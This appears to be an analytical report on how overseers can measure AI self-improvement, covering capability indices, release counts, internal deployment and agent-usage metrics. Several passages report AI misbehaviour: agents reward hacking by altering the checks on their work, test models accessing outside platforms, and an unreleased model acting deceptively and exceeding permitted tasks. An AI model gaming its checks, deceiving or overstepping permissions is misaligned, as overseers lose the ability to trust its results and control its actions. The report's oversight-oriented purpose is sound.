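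If an organization's models are passing through the flat range, a modest improvement might increase their time horizon tenfold in a few months, and an overseer could mistake that for a dramatic acceleration. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend in METR's data. They suggest publishing the curve that relates human time to difficulty alongside the horizons, and an organization could easily do the same for its own tests.

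Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers, because the tasks are unrealistic and the sample of people is small and biased. The sampling problem matters less to an organization that only wants to compare its new model with its old one, but the lack of realism matters a great deal, because a model can improve on tidy programming exercises without getting better at the organization's work.

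The organization could respond by building a time horizon from its own tasks, but that requires people who can still do them. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts by people, which took 2,529 hours. A hospital or agency where AI has done most of the work for years may have few such people left. It would be wise to time staff on a broad set of tasks before AI takes them over, and to keep the results.

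### A single score from many tests

Epoch AI's capability index needs no human times. It combines the results of many tests into one score per model, even if no model has taken all of them. The method resembles item response theory, which exam boards use to compare candidates who answered different questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use this formula:

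score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the difficulty of the test, measured on the same scale. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. The slope α is large when a test's questions are all about equally hard, so scores rise quickly once a model reaches that level. The researchers fitted all three quantities at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests.

Their estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 are 1.77 and 2.65. The table shows what these models would score on three invented tests with a slope of 3.

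| Test | Difficulty | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.0 | 91% | 99% |
| Medium | 2.2 | 22% | 79% |
| Hard | 4.0 | 0.1% | 2% |

The medium test separates the models clearly, while the others barely do. The same calculation works in reverse, from a score to an estimate of capability:

C = D + ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ α

If the easy test has 200 questions, a model that answers 99% of them correctly has an estimated capability of 2.53, and one more correct answer would raise that to 2.76. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, so one lucky answer would look like five months of progress. On the medium test, one more correct answer out of 200 would raise GPT-5's estimate by only about 0.01.

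The scale has no natural zero, because adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore fix one test, WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. An organization with its own index has to keep a similar fixed point, or its reported capability could shift when analysts update the calculation. It should also recalculate the whole series whenever it adds a test. Ho and colleagues think they have somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models have done well on them yet.

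The index agrees reasonably well with the time horizon. Ho and colleagues converted the index into a time horizon in minutes with the formula exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), which gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 181 minutes for GPT-5. METR's figures were about 4 minutes and 3 hours. This agreement is reassuring, but both scales rely heavily on tests with clear answers, so they could easily have the same blind spots.

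A single number can also hide specialization. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a programming test than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse on a test involving images. If an organization's AI were improving mainly at AI research, a general index could rise less than its research skills did. Separate indices for AI research and for the organization's ordinary work would make that easier to notice.

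Anthropic maintains its own version of the index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal tests, according to the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few models have taken both the internal and the public tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. METR used Anthropic's version in its November 2026 study of the company and estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up in progress, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval was this wide even though METR had hundreds of tests and full access to the scores.

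### Anthropic's training-code and research-direction tests

An organization can also track one narrow skill that matters directly to self-improvement. At every release, Anthropic gives the new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The new model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

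The series is useful because its goal and scoring stayed fixed and it has no pass mark that every good model eventually reaches. But stating the speedups as multiples makes the later gains look larger than they are. Opus 4 cut the running time to about a third of the original, and Mythos Preview cut it to about 2%. Going from a 26-fold to a 52-fold speedup is another doubling, but it saves only 2% of the original running time.

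Anthropic also cautions that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and warns against reading it as a speed-up in real training. A METR experiment, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, shows how much the starting code matters. Six AI models worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. Starting from an advanced version of their code, with up to $10,000 for each run, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress.

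These were different models from Mythos Preview, so the two experiments do not measure the same thing. Still, the gap between 52 times and 1.5% is so large that the starting code probably explains most of it. An organization running this kind of test should keep the starting code fixed to see the trend. It should also try its models on the code it uses in practice, where gains would save compute.

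METR used the speedrun to develop another scale, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement, counting labour, experiments and the cost of running the AI. Below that budget, the AI is cheaper. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% speed-up, though it calls the figure very uncertain. The AI models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. An AI-run organization could use such a scale to estimate when having its AI improve its own training code becomes cheaper than hiring engineers.

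Anthropic's other series tests research judgement. Its staff picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour in real working sessions from January to March 2026. They showed Claude models the work up to each of those moments and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the tested model or the researcher made the better suggestion. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

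The 51% is not evidence that Claude had matched human researchers, because Anthropic chose moments at which the person had gone wrong. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The rise to 64% is more informative, but the sample is small. Each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points, so the two ranges overlap slightly. The comparison is probably more precise than that, because every model was tested on the same moments. Another weakness is that the judge is a Claude model, which may prefer answers that resemble its own, and that preference could grow or shrink with each new version. Anthropic could check this by asking experienced researchers to judge a sample without knowing who made each suggestion.

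### When the tests become too easy

Most tests eventually saturate. Anthropic gives the example of CORE-Bench, which checks whether an AI can reproduce the results of published research from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. Tests often saturate below 100% because some of the questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers. An organization might then wrongly conclude that its AI had stopped improving.

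In early 2026, METR's suite ran short of tasks hard enough for the strongest models. Estimating a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, requires some tasks that the model usually fails. If the model solves most of the longest tasks, its time horizon is longer than any task tested, and the estimate is an extrapolation. Lee reports that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. He concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real or a statistical artefact.

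In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. In March it corrected a mistake in its statistical method. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected older ones less. METR (2026) explained that results become more sensitive to such statistical choices as the suite runs out of hard tasks. In May it estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its measurements above that length were unreliable.

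A broad index also saturates, though more gradually. Most of the tests in Anthropic's index were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made the model's score less certain. An organization can watch for saturation by counting how many tasks its best model still fails. It should start writing harder tasks well before that number nears zero, because long tasks are slow to build. Testers must design them, find people to spend days attempting them, and check that the scoring works.

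METR published its next round of results on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report evidence from public models and warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

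### Cheating, new scaffolds and leaked questions

An agent sometimes gets a high score without doing the task, for instance by altering the program that checks its work. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR flags suspicious runs using AI models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review them before it finalizes the score. How testers treat these runs can affect the score more than the model's real ability does.

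OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is an extreme case. In June 2026, METR estimated its time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the agent cheated. Counting those runs as failures lowers the estimate, and counting them as successes raises it. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. The two higher figures are also far above 16 hours, the level at which METR considers its measurements unreliable.

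The safest rule for a series of capability tests is probably to count cheating as failure and report the share of runs with cheating separately. This can underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, so testers might fix the loophole and run the task again. They would then need to rerun the older models on the repaired task too. Changing the rule partway through the series can make the results jump even if the models' capabilities haven't changed.

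A new scaffold can have a similar effect, like the one that lifted Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. If an organization introduced such a scaffold at the same time as a new model, its records would show a huge gain and nobody would know the source. Testers can separate the effects by running both models with both scaffolds. Here is an invented example:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 58% |
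| New model | 60% | 75% |

The new model adds 10 points with the old scaffold, and the new scaffold adds 8 points with the old model. Together they add 25, so the other 7 points come from the new model using the new scaffold better than the old model does. All 25 points are improvements in the organization's AI.

Test questions can also leak into training through carelessness, for instance if an organization saves the logs of its test runs and later trains on all its logs. In an AI-run organization, the agents that gather training data might also have access to the test questions. The agents could include these questions without intending to deceive, because they resemble the work the next model needs to do.

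To detect leaks, testers can write some new tasks of the same kind for every round. If a model gets 90% on the old tasks and 70% on the new ones, while its predecessor got 70% on both, most of the apparent gain probably comes from memorization. The new tasks have to be about as hard as the old ones, and the predecessor's equal scores are evidence that they are. Testers should also store the tasks where the training staff and their agents can't read them.

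### Work that software cannot score

These precautions protect the comparison between models, but the tests can still favour the wrong kind of work. Most use tasks that a program can check, and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply to such tasks because the program's result can serve as the reward. Models therefore tend to improve fastest on the work that is easiest to test, such as programming and mathematics. Naam describes this as a selection bias towards cut-and-dried tasks. Chan and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks concentrate on software engineering and neglect other parts of research, such as generating ideas and deciding which to pursue.

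METR's November update includes some tasks that require judgement. In one, AI models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments worse than people did. An organization that used only automatically scored tests would have missed these weaknesses, and might have given its AI far more responsibility for research than it could handle.

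Kwa and colleagues rated many of their tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as novelty or limited resources. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate to the less messy ones. However, all those tasks had automatic scoring and the models dated from 2025 or earlier, so this finding may not apply to research judgement now.

An organization can measure its models' judgement by having people grade a sample of the models' open-ended work in each round. Graders' standards tend to rise as they get used to better work, which could make progress look like stagnation. To correct for this, the organization can mix some of last year's work in with the new work without telling the graders which is which. If last year's work now gets lower marks than it did at the time, the graders have become stricter, and the organization can raise the new marks to compensate.

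## Counting new model versions

A full round of capability tests takes METR a week or more, and few organizations will want to run one every month. Counting new versions takes almost no work, because deployment logs and release notes already contain the dates. If an organization replaced its main model twice last year and six times this year, overseers could reasonably suspect that work on its AI has sped up. Whether they are right depends on what counts as a version and how much each version improves on the last.

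### What to count

An organization could record when it starts training a model, when its staff or agents first use it, when it becomes the default for daily work, and when the public gets access. Recording the start of training gives overseers the longest warning. But some large runs fail, and engineers start many small runs to try out ideas, so somebody has to choose a minimum size for a run to count.

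First internal use matters most for self-improvement, because from then on the model can help build its successor. But it is hard to date, because a team may try a new checkpoint every few days and keep very few. Counting only the checkpoints that become the default for daily work leaves out those trials. Public releases are the easiest to see from outside, but an AI-run hospital that trains its own models might never release one, so its release count would stay at zero however fast its AI improved.

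An organization's default model may not be its strongest. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI released two models, which its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as a frontier model for the hardest projects and an efficient one for everyday work. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that many OpenAI employees use Sol, the cheaper model, by default. A log of default models at OpenAI would therefore include Sol for those employees and might omit Astra.

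OpenAI's launches that autumn can give very different counts. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, reports that the company released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month. According to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra followed, and then the two GPT-6.2 models. On 23 November another "GPT-6.2" reached ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode. Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*, identifies it as a version of Sol tuned for chat.

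That makes eight launches in less than twelve weeks. Counting version numbers gives three (6, 6.1 and 6.2), and counting only launches in the most capable line, Astra, gives two.

It isn't obvious whether the chat version should be counted separately. Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場* (2026) reports that the chat version scored 71.7% for image understanding in OpenAI's internal tests, up from 47.4%, and followed complex instructions 78.1% of the time, up from 62.5%. These large gains are measured against GPT-6, the previous chat model, so they combine Sol's gains with any from the tuning. They don't show how much the chat version differs from Sol, which OpenAI had released six days earlier.

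### Versions per year and gain per version

The count is connected to the growth of capability by a simple identity:

growth per year = versions per year × average gain per version

If an organization releases N versions in T years and its AI's capability rises by G points in total, the right-hand side is (N ÷ T) × (G ÷ N). N cancels, leaving the growth rate, G ÷ T.

On Epoch AI's capability index, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of 17 points in 13 months. OpenAI set nine records after GPT-5, the last with Astra. Some of these records came from variants of the same model, such as a standard and a more expensive version. Merging the variants leaves five records.

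| | Every record | Variants merged |
|---|---|---|
| Records after GPT-5 | 9 | 5 |
| Records per year | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Average gain per record | 1.9 points | 3.4 points |
| Growth per year | 15.7 points | 15.7 points |

A headline that OpenAI had set more than eight records in a year would sound much more dramatic than one reporting fewer than five, but both would describe the same growth. The count could double because engineers divided the same progress into smaller steps.

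Something similar has happened across the industry. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and since then the lead has changed hands 17 times, or roughly seven times a year through July 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. New leaders therefore appeared about seven times as often while capability grew about twice as fast, so the average step shrank to roughly a quarter of its former size. The comparison is rough because the periods don't match exactly and the early scores are very uncertain, but an overseer who relied on the count would have greatly overestimated the acceleration.

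This figure also depends on the counting rule. Globaia, a website that charts the same index, counts only 12 changes of leader since GPT-4, because it leaves out cases in which a laboratory's new model overtakes one of its own.

The gain from a single version is often smaller than the measurement error, which limits the obvious remedy of measuring every version. Epoch AI put GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, at 152.0, with a range of 149.0 to 157.0. GPT-5's score of 150.0 falls inside that range, so nobody could be confident from these scores alone that four months of work had produced a better model. The 17-point gain over the 13 months to Astra is more than twice the width of the typical range for a single model, so the yearly growth rate is much more certain than the gain of any one version.

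An organization could make its count more meaningful by counting a new version only when its best model scores a fixed step, say 8 points, above the last version counted. Each counted version would then represent about the same amount of progress, and the time between them would measure speed directly. OpenAI would have had two such steps between GPT-5 and Astra. However, overseers would wait about half a year for each new data point. A smaller step would give more frequent data, but the organization would need more precise tests to tell a real step from chance.

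### What moves a release date

Companies release models for business reasons, which include price as well as capability. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Sol outscores GPT-6 Astra on LifeVal, one of its evaluations, at about one-seventh of the cost. A count of record-setting models would leave out Sol because the new Astra is stronger. But a research team that switched its agents from GPT-6 Astra to Sol could run about seven times as many on such work for the same money. Cheaper models may therefore speed up self-improvement more than some record-setting ones.

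Competition can also affect a version's release date. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra appeared days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI hurried, but a company that wants attention has reason to bring a launch forward by a week or two. This makes little difference to a yearly count, but it can move a version into the previous quarter, making releases appear to speed up and then slow down.

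Some models have several release dates. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organizations in its Daybreak Access programme and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a longer gap between limited and public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that partner organizations were using it to find and fix software bugs before its public release. An analyst has to decide which date to use and apply the same rule to every model.

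A model can also change without getting a new name. Early testers of GPT-6.2 complained that the models ran in unproductive loops and abandoned tasks too soon. Keverenge reports that OpenAI attributed the complaints to some reviewers having missed last-minute improvements. If so, those reviewers tested a different checkpoint from the one customers received, and the release notes listed both as one version.

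Safety decisions can delay or prevent a release. OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems after incidents in which test versions of its models accessed outside platforms. Bloomberg reports that training had only recently resumed, with the models' internet access cut off, when GPT-6.2 Astra came out. OpenAI would have looked very busy in November by a count of releases, but a count of training starts would probably have shown a gap in the preceding weeks. That gap might not affect releases until months later.

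### Models that stay inside the company

Unlike the pause, which affected the pace of training, OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra affected only what the public could see. In late September 2026, the company announced that it would not launch the model in October as planned. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on those points.

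OpenAI kept the model for further training. Gangwar says it was expected to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in handling tasks without human help, the ability that would matter most for automated research. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached customers on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. For most of that time, the public record showed GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's strongest model, although the company already had one that it expected to be considerably better. The version numbers alone don't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra grew out of that unreleased model or came from separate work.

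Another OpenAI model became known through its results on 6 October 2026, when the company published 722 mathematics manuscripts that the unreleased model had produced (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Many of them include proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the results without such proofs could contain errors. The manuscripts are good evidence that the company had a very capable mathematical system that no release count included. They are weaker evidence about growth, because OpenAI chose what to publish and no earlier model had attempted the same problems under the same conditions.

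Researchers had expected such a gap. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, assumes that the most advanced systems will first be used inside the companies that develop them. One risk it describes is a company using a misaligned system in its own AI research. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) criticized safety policies that focus on testing before public release. Such tests make sense for cars and toys, where the main risk is to the customer, but an AI model can do harm while only its developer has access to it.

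A company that starts its records on a model's release date leaves out the weeks or months in which the model may already be doing research on its successor. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI used both GPT-6.2 models internally before their release. OpenAI also determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement in its safety rules, and called it the first model with that rating that it had deployed "externally". That wording leaves open whether an internal model had reached the threshold earlier. Going by the release date, GPT-6.2 Astra reached the threshold on 17 November, but it must have had the ability by the end of its training.

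It is harder to tell how long the gap usually lasts, because companies rarely announce when internal use begins. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) each have a section on internal deployment, which would be a natural place to publish the date. Anthropic's three unreleased models from July to October 2026 became publicly known mainly because METR had access to the company's records. Without such access, or a requirement that companies report internal models, outsiders can only establish that a gap exists.

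### The time from one internal model to the next

The time from a model's first internal use to its successor's is a better measure of self-improvement than the number of releases. If each model helps build the next, this interval is the length of one cycle of self-improvement. There are signs that models have begun to do this. Axios reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to have other models play a significant role in supervising its training.

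In this invented example, the organization holds back its newest model for safety checks:

| Model | First internal use | Public release |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 January | 1 March |
| B | 1 May | 1 June |
| C | 1 August | 1 November |

The interval between releases grows from three months to five, so the public would conclude that progress is slowing. But the interval between first internal uses shrinks from four months to three. If model C improves on B as much as B improved on A, the organization's capability is growing a third faster than before. If C's gain is only three quarters as large, the growth rate has not changed, and engineers are delivering smaller updates more often. Like the count, the interval must be combined with a measured gain to show how fast capability is growing.

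The organization would need a clear definition of first use, because a few engineers may try a model long before anyone depends on it. One option is the date on which the new model takes over half of a given kind of work. Ideally, the organization would record this date separately for AI research and for its ordinary services. If its research agents change models every two months and the agents that answer the public change once a year, the organization is using its best AI to improve its own AI first. There may be a good reason, such as caution about using new models with the public, but overseers should ask for it.

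Names are a poor basis for such a log, especially when agents assign them. It is more reliable to identify each model by a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if any of them changes. The log would then include silent updates, like the last-minute changes to GPT-6.2, but also trivial ones, so the organization would still have to test which updates made a difference. If it updated its model a little every day, there would be no clear generations to count, and it would do better to test on fixed dates. The hash also doesn't change when the scaffold improves, so scaffold improvements need their own log.

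If an organization rents its models, the intervals between new versions will mostly depend on its supplier. An overseer could learn more from how long the organization takes to adopt a new model after it becomes available, although this delay reflects the organization's eagerness for new AI more than self-improvement.

The interval also determines how much time overseers have to do their work. If a full test takes two weeks, it takes up almost a fifth of the 75 days between the two Astra releases. If the interval fell to seven weeks, the test would take up more than a quarter of it, and the next model might be in use before anyone had finished discussing the results. An organization that shortens the interval should also shorten its tests, or keep each new model out of research on its successor until the tests are complete.

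## Measuring how much an organization uses its own AI

A log of first internal use shows when an organization began using a new model. To measure how much work the model then does, the organization can use automatic computer records of tokens, running hours, lines of code and experiments, and it can survey its staff. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures of all these kinds, and nearly all rose steeply in 2026, but by very different amounts. OpenAI's median researcher generated 56 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as much code to the company's codebase as in 2024, and its research staff estimated that AI had raised their output about fourfold. These multiples cover different periods, but much of the difference between them probably comes from what each one measures.

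### Tokens and their price

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, that a model reads or writes. Token counts are the most direct record of how heavily people use a model, because the servers that run it process every token. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) is the source of the 56-fold rise. It also reports that median use rose 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department. An overseer can learn more from comparing departments than from any single multiple. If use grows four times as much on the team that develops an agency's AI as among the staff who process claims, the agency's AI is probably doing a growing share of its work on AI itself.

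A few heavy users can dominate a token count. The average OpenAI worker generates more than 85% of their output tokens with Codex, the company's coding agent, but Codex accounts for 99.8% of the company's output tokens. The company-wide share is higher because the people who use Codex most generate far more tokens than everyone else, so it reflects their use more than a typical worker's.

A token count also rises when an agent retries a failed step or writes longer explanations, and it falls when an improved model reaches the same answer in fewer steps. Staff can raise the count on purpose if managers reward high counts. *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*, an unsigned blog post on VibecodedThis, reports that Amazon shut down an internal ranking of token use after employees gamed it.

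Companies often convert tokens into dollars so that they can add up the use of cheap and expensive models. OpenAI did this for August, when its researchers used more than $600 of tokens a day at the median and $7,000 at the 90th percentile. The company counts any member of its research organization as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The figures cover most, but not all, of their agent use.

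In a group of 1,000 researchers with OpenAI's distribution of use, the top tenth would use at least $700,000 a day, while the lower half would use about $300,000 at most. An organization could double its use of agents in research without changing the median if the extra use came from its heaviest users.

These dollar values measure spending, so an overseer who includes inference in the spending share and also treats the values as evidence of output counts the same quantity twice. The values aren't the company's actual costs either, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the $600 that way.

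Prices can also change the figure when the work stays the same. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, describes OpenAI's chart of the median researcher's daily use. The median stays near zero through February, reaches about $50 by April and $150 by June, and climbs to roughly $600 by late August. He guesses that the jump in late July came when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, and if Astra's tokens cost more than those of the previous model, higher prices explain part of the rise. Conversely, researchers who switch to a cheaper model such as GPT-6.2 Sol could appear to use agents far less.

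Token spending can grow much faster than the work it pays for. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company that paid for its developers' AI tools without any limit. Its monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Over the same period, the number of pull requests per developer rose to about 1.7 times its July level. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for review before it joins the main codebase. The company therefore spent about twelve times as much on Claude Code per pull request in April 2026 as in July 2025.

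### Agent running time

Measuring AI use by running time avoids the price problem. OpenAI adds up the hours its coding agents run and divides by eight to get agent-workdays. In mid-August 2026, its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, or about 25 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour day a researcher worked. That is roughly one agent per researcher running around the clock. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than the staff worked.

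An agent-workday measures activity, and the amount of human work it replaces varies. Kahn reports that OpenAI's agents produce "more than three days of research output" for every day its researchers work, but OpenAI did not claim this. In one case at Anthropic, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the cause in about two hours. A person would normally take two or three days, so about a tenth of an agent-workday replaced each day of human work.

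In the other example, Anthropic's researchers asked agents to find out whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two people had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between poor and perfect supervision. The agents closed 97% of it, but they ran for 800 hours in total, or 100 workdays, about ten times as long as the two people worked, so a ratio of agent time to human time would not have shown how useful the agents were.

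Running time rises when agents wait for a test to finish or when a model generates text more slowly. If a new model does the same work twice as fast, the number of agent-workdays halves. Agent time also depends on human time, because people have to steer the agents. At OpenAI in the six months to July 2026, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

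The ratio is also misleading when an organization is replacing its staff. If a hospital's agents run for a total of 300 workdays each day alongside 100 people, the ratio is 3. If half the staff leave and the agents do the same work as before, the ratio doubles to 6. An AI-run organization would do better to report the total hours its agents run on each kind of work, because any figure per employee would rise without limit as employees left.

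### Agents running at once

Another measure is how many agents run at the same time. OpenAI tracks how many of its researchers run four or more at once, and the number is rising. It counts each person's daily peak, including subagents, which are agents started by other agents. A researcher whose agent launches twenty subagents for five minutes therefore has the same peak as one who keeps twenty agents busy all day. By June 2026, however, people at the 99th percentile of daily users at OpenAI regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day, equal to at least two and a half agents running around the clock.

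Anthropic publishes a total rather than a per-person figure. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Raj adds that the figure covers the company's most-used internal platform, so agents on other platforms would add to it.

If Anthropic's 30,000 agents ran day and night, they would add up to 90,000 eight-hour agent-workdays a day. Comparing that with OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 requires knowing the number of people involved. With 3,000 people, Anthropic's ratio would be 30 agent-workdays for each human workday, and with 10,000 people it would be 9. Anthropic's figure also covers engineering as well as research, and the two companies may count subagents differently.

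A count of agents also doesn't show whether they are busy. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its agents made in August. If these all came from the same 30,000 agents, each one made a decision about every 80 seconds on average, so most of them were probably working, though a busy agent may be repeating a failed attempt.

### The share of code written by AI

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released an early version of Claude Code. Anthropic counts the lines of merged code that it can attribute to Claude. It calls the figure conservative because its attribution system has gaps and the other lines include files that software generated automatically. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they also count scripts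 and experimental code.

The percentage depends heavily on the unit and on how analysts detect AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organizations, most of them prominent AI developers, and reports traceable use of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of its study period. This figure is a minimum, because developers can use AI without leaving a trace. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-authored rose from almost zero to about 90%. The company applied the labels itself, and the researchers couldn't observe how.

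A high share of AI-written code doesn't mean that an organization produces more. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognize AI-generated Python functions and applied it to the public work of about 160,000 developers. They estimate that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States but has raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%. If AI code simply came on top of what people would have written anyway, a 29% share would raise total output by 41%. The comparison is rough because the 29% and 3.6% figures don't cover the same code, but it suggests that most of the AI's functions replaced ones that people would have written themselves.

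Code per engineer at Anthropic rose about eightfold. If Claude's 80% share had come on top of a constant amount of other code, the total would have risen only fivefold. The lines per engineer that Anthropic did not attribute to Claude could be as much as 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers now mostly direct and review Claude's work, so they are unlikely to be typing more than before. Much of the unattributed code is probably automatically generated files, or Claude's own work that the attribution system missed.

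The share also cannot exceed 100%. Once it passes 90%, it can rise by less than 10 percentage points, even if the AI's work doubles every few months. An AI-run organization would start near 100%, so its overseers could learn almost nothing from the share about how fast the AI's work is growing.

### Code per engineer

Code per engineer has no ceiling, but the size of the rise depends on the baseline period an organization chooses. The introduction to Anthropic's page compares current output with 2021–2025, while the main text compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024. The 2024 baseline is more reliable because the company says that output per engineer was constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025. Including 2025 would raise the baseline, so the same output would give a smaller multiple.

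The average also depends on who is counted. Thomas Kwa of METR, in a note giving his own opinion, which some of his colleagues dispute, points out that Anthropic divides by "active contributors", meaning everyone who has written code in the past twelve months. If sales staff start writing a little code with Claude's help, they pull the average down. If occasional contributors stop writing code, the average rises, although Kwa (2026) thinks this is unlikely to explain the result.

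Anthropic says that eightfold is almost certainly an overstatement of the real gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity over quality. Kwa estimates how large the real gain might be. He starts from a standard economic formula for work that needs two inputs, here code and everything else a researcher does:

output per researcher = (code multiple)^β

The exponent β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at 50%, roughly the median of what people told him was reasonable, and assumes that AI gives no help with other work. Eight times the code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. The gain is less than eightfold because researchers still choose experiments, interpret results and talk to colleagues at the old speed.

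AI also tends to write more lines for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. The table applies Kwa's formula to Anthropic's quarterly figures, with and without a correction for the extra lines.

| Quarter | Code per engineer, relative to the baseline | Output per researcher | Output per researcher if AI code is 1.83 times as long |
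|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Q1 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Q2 2026 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |

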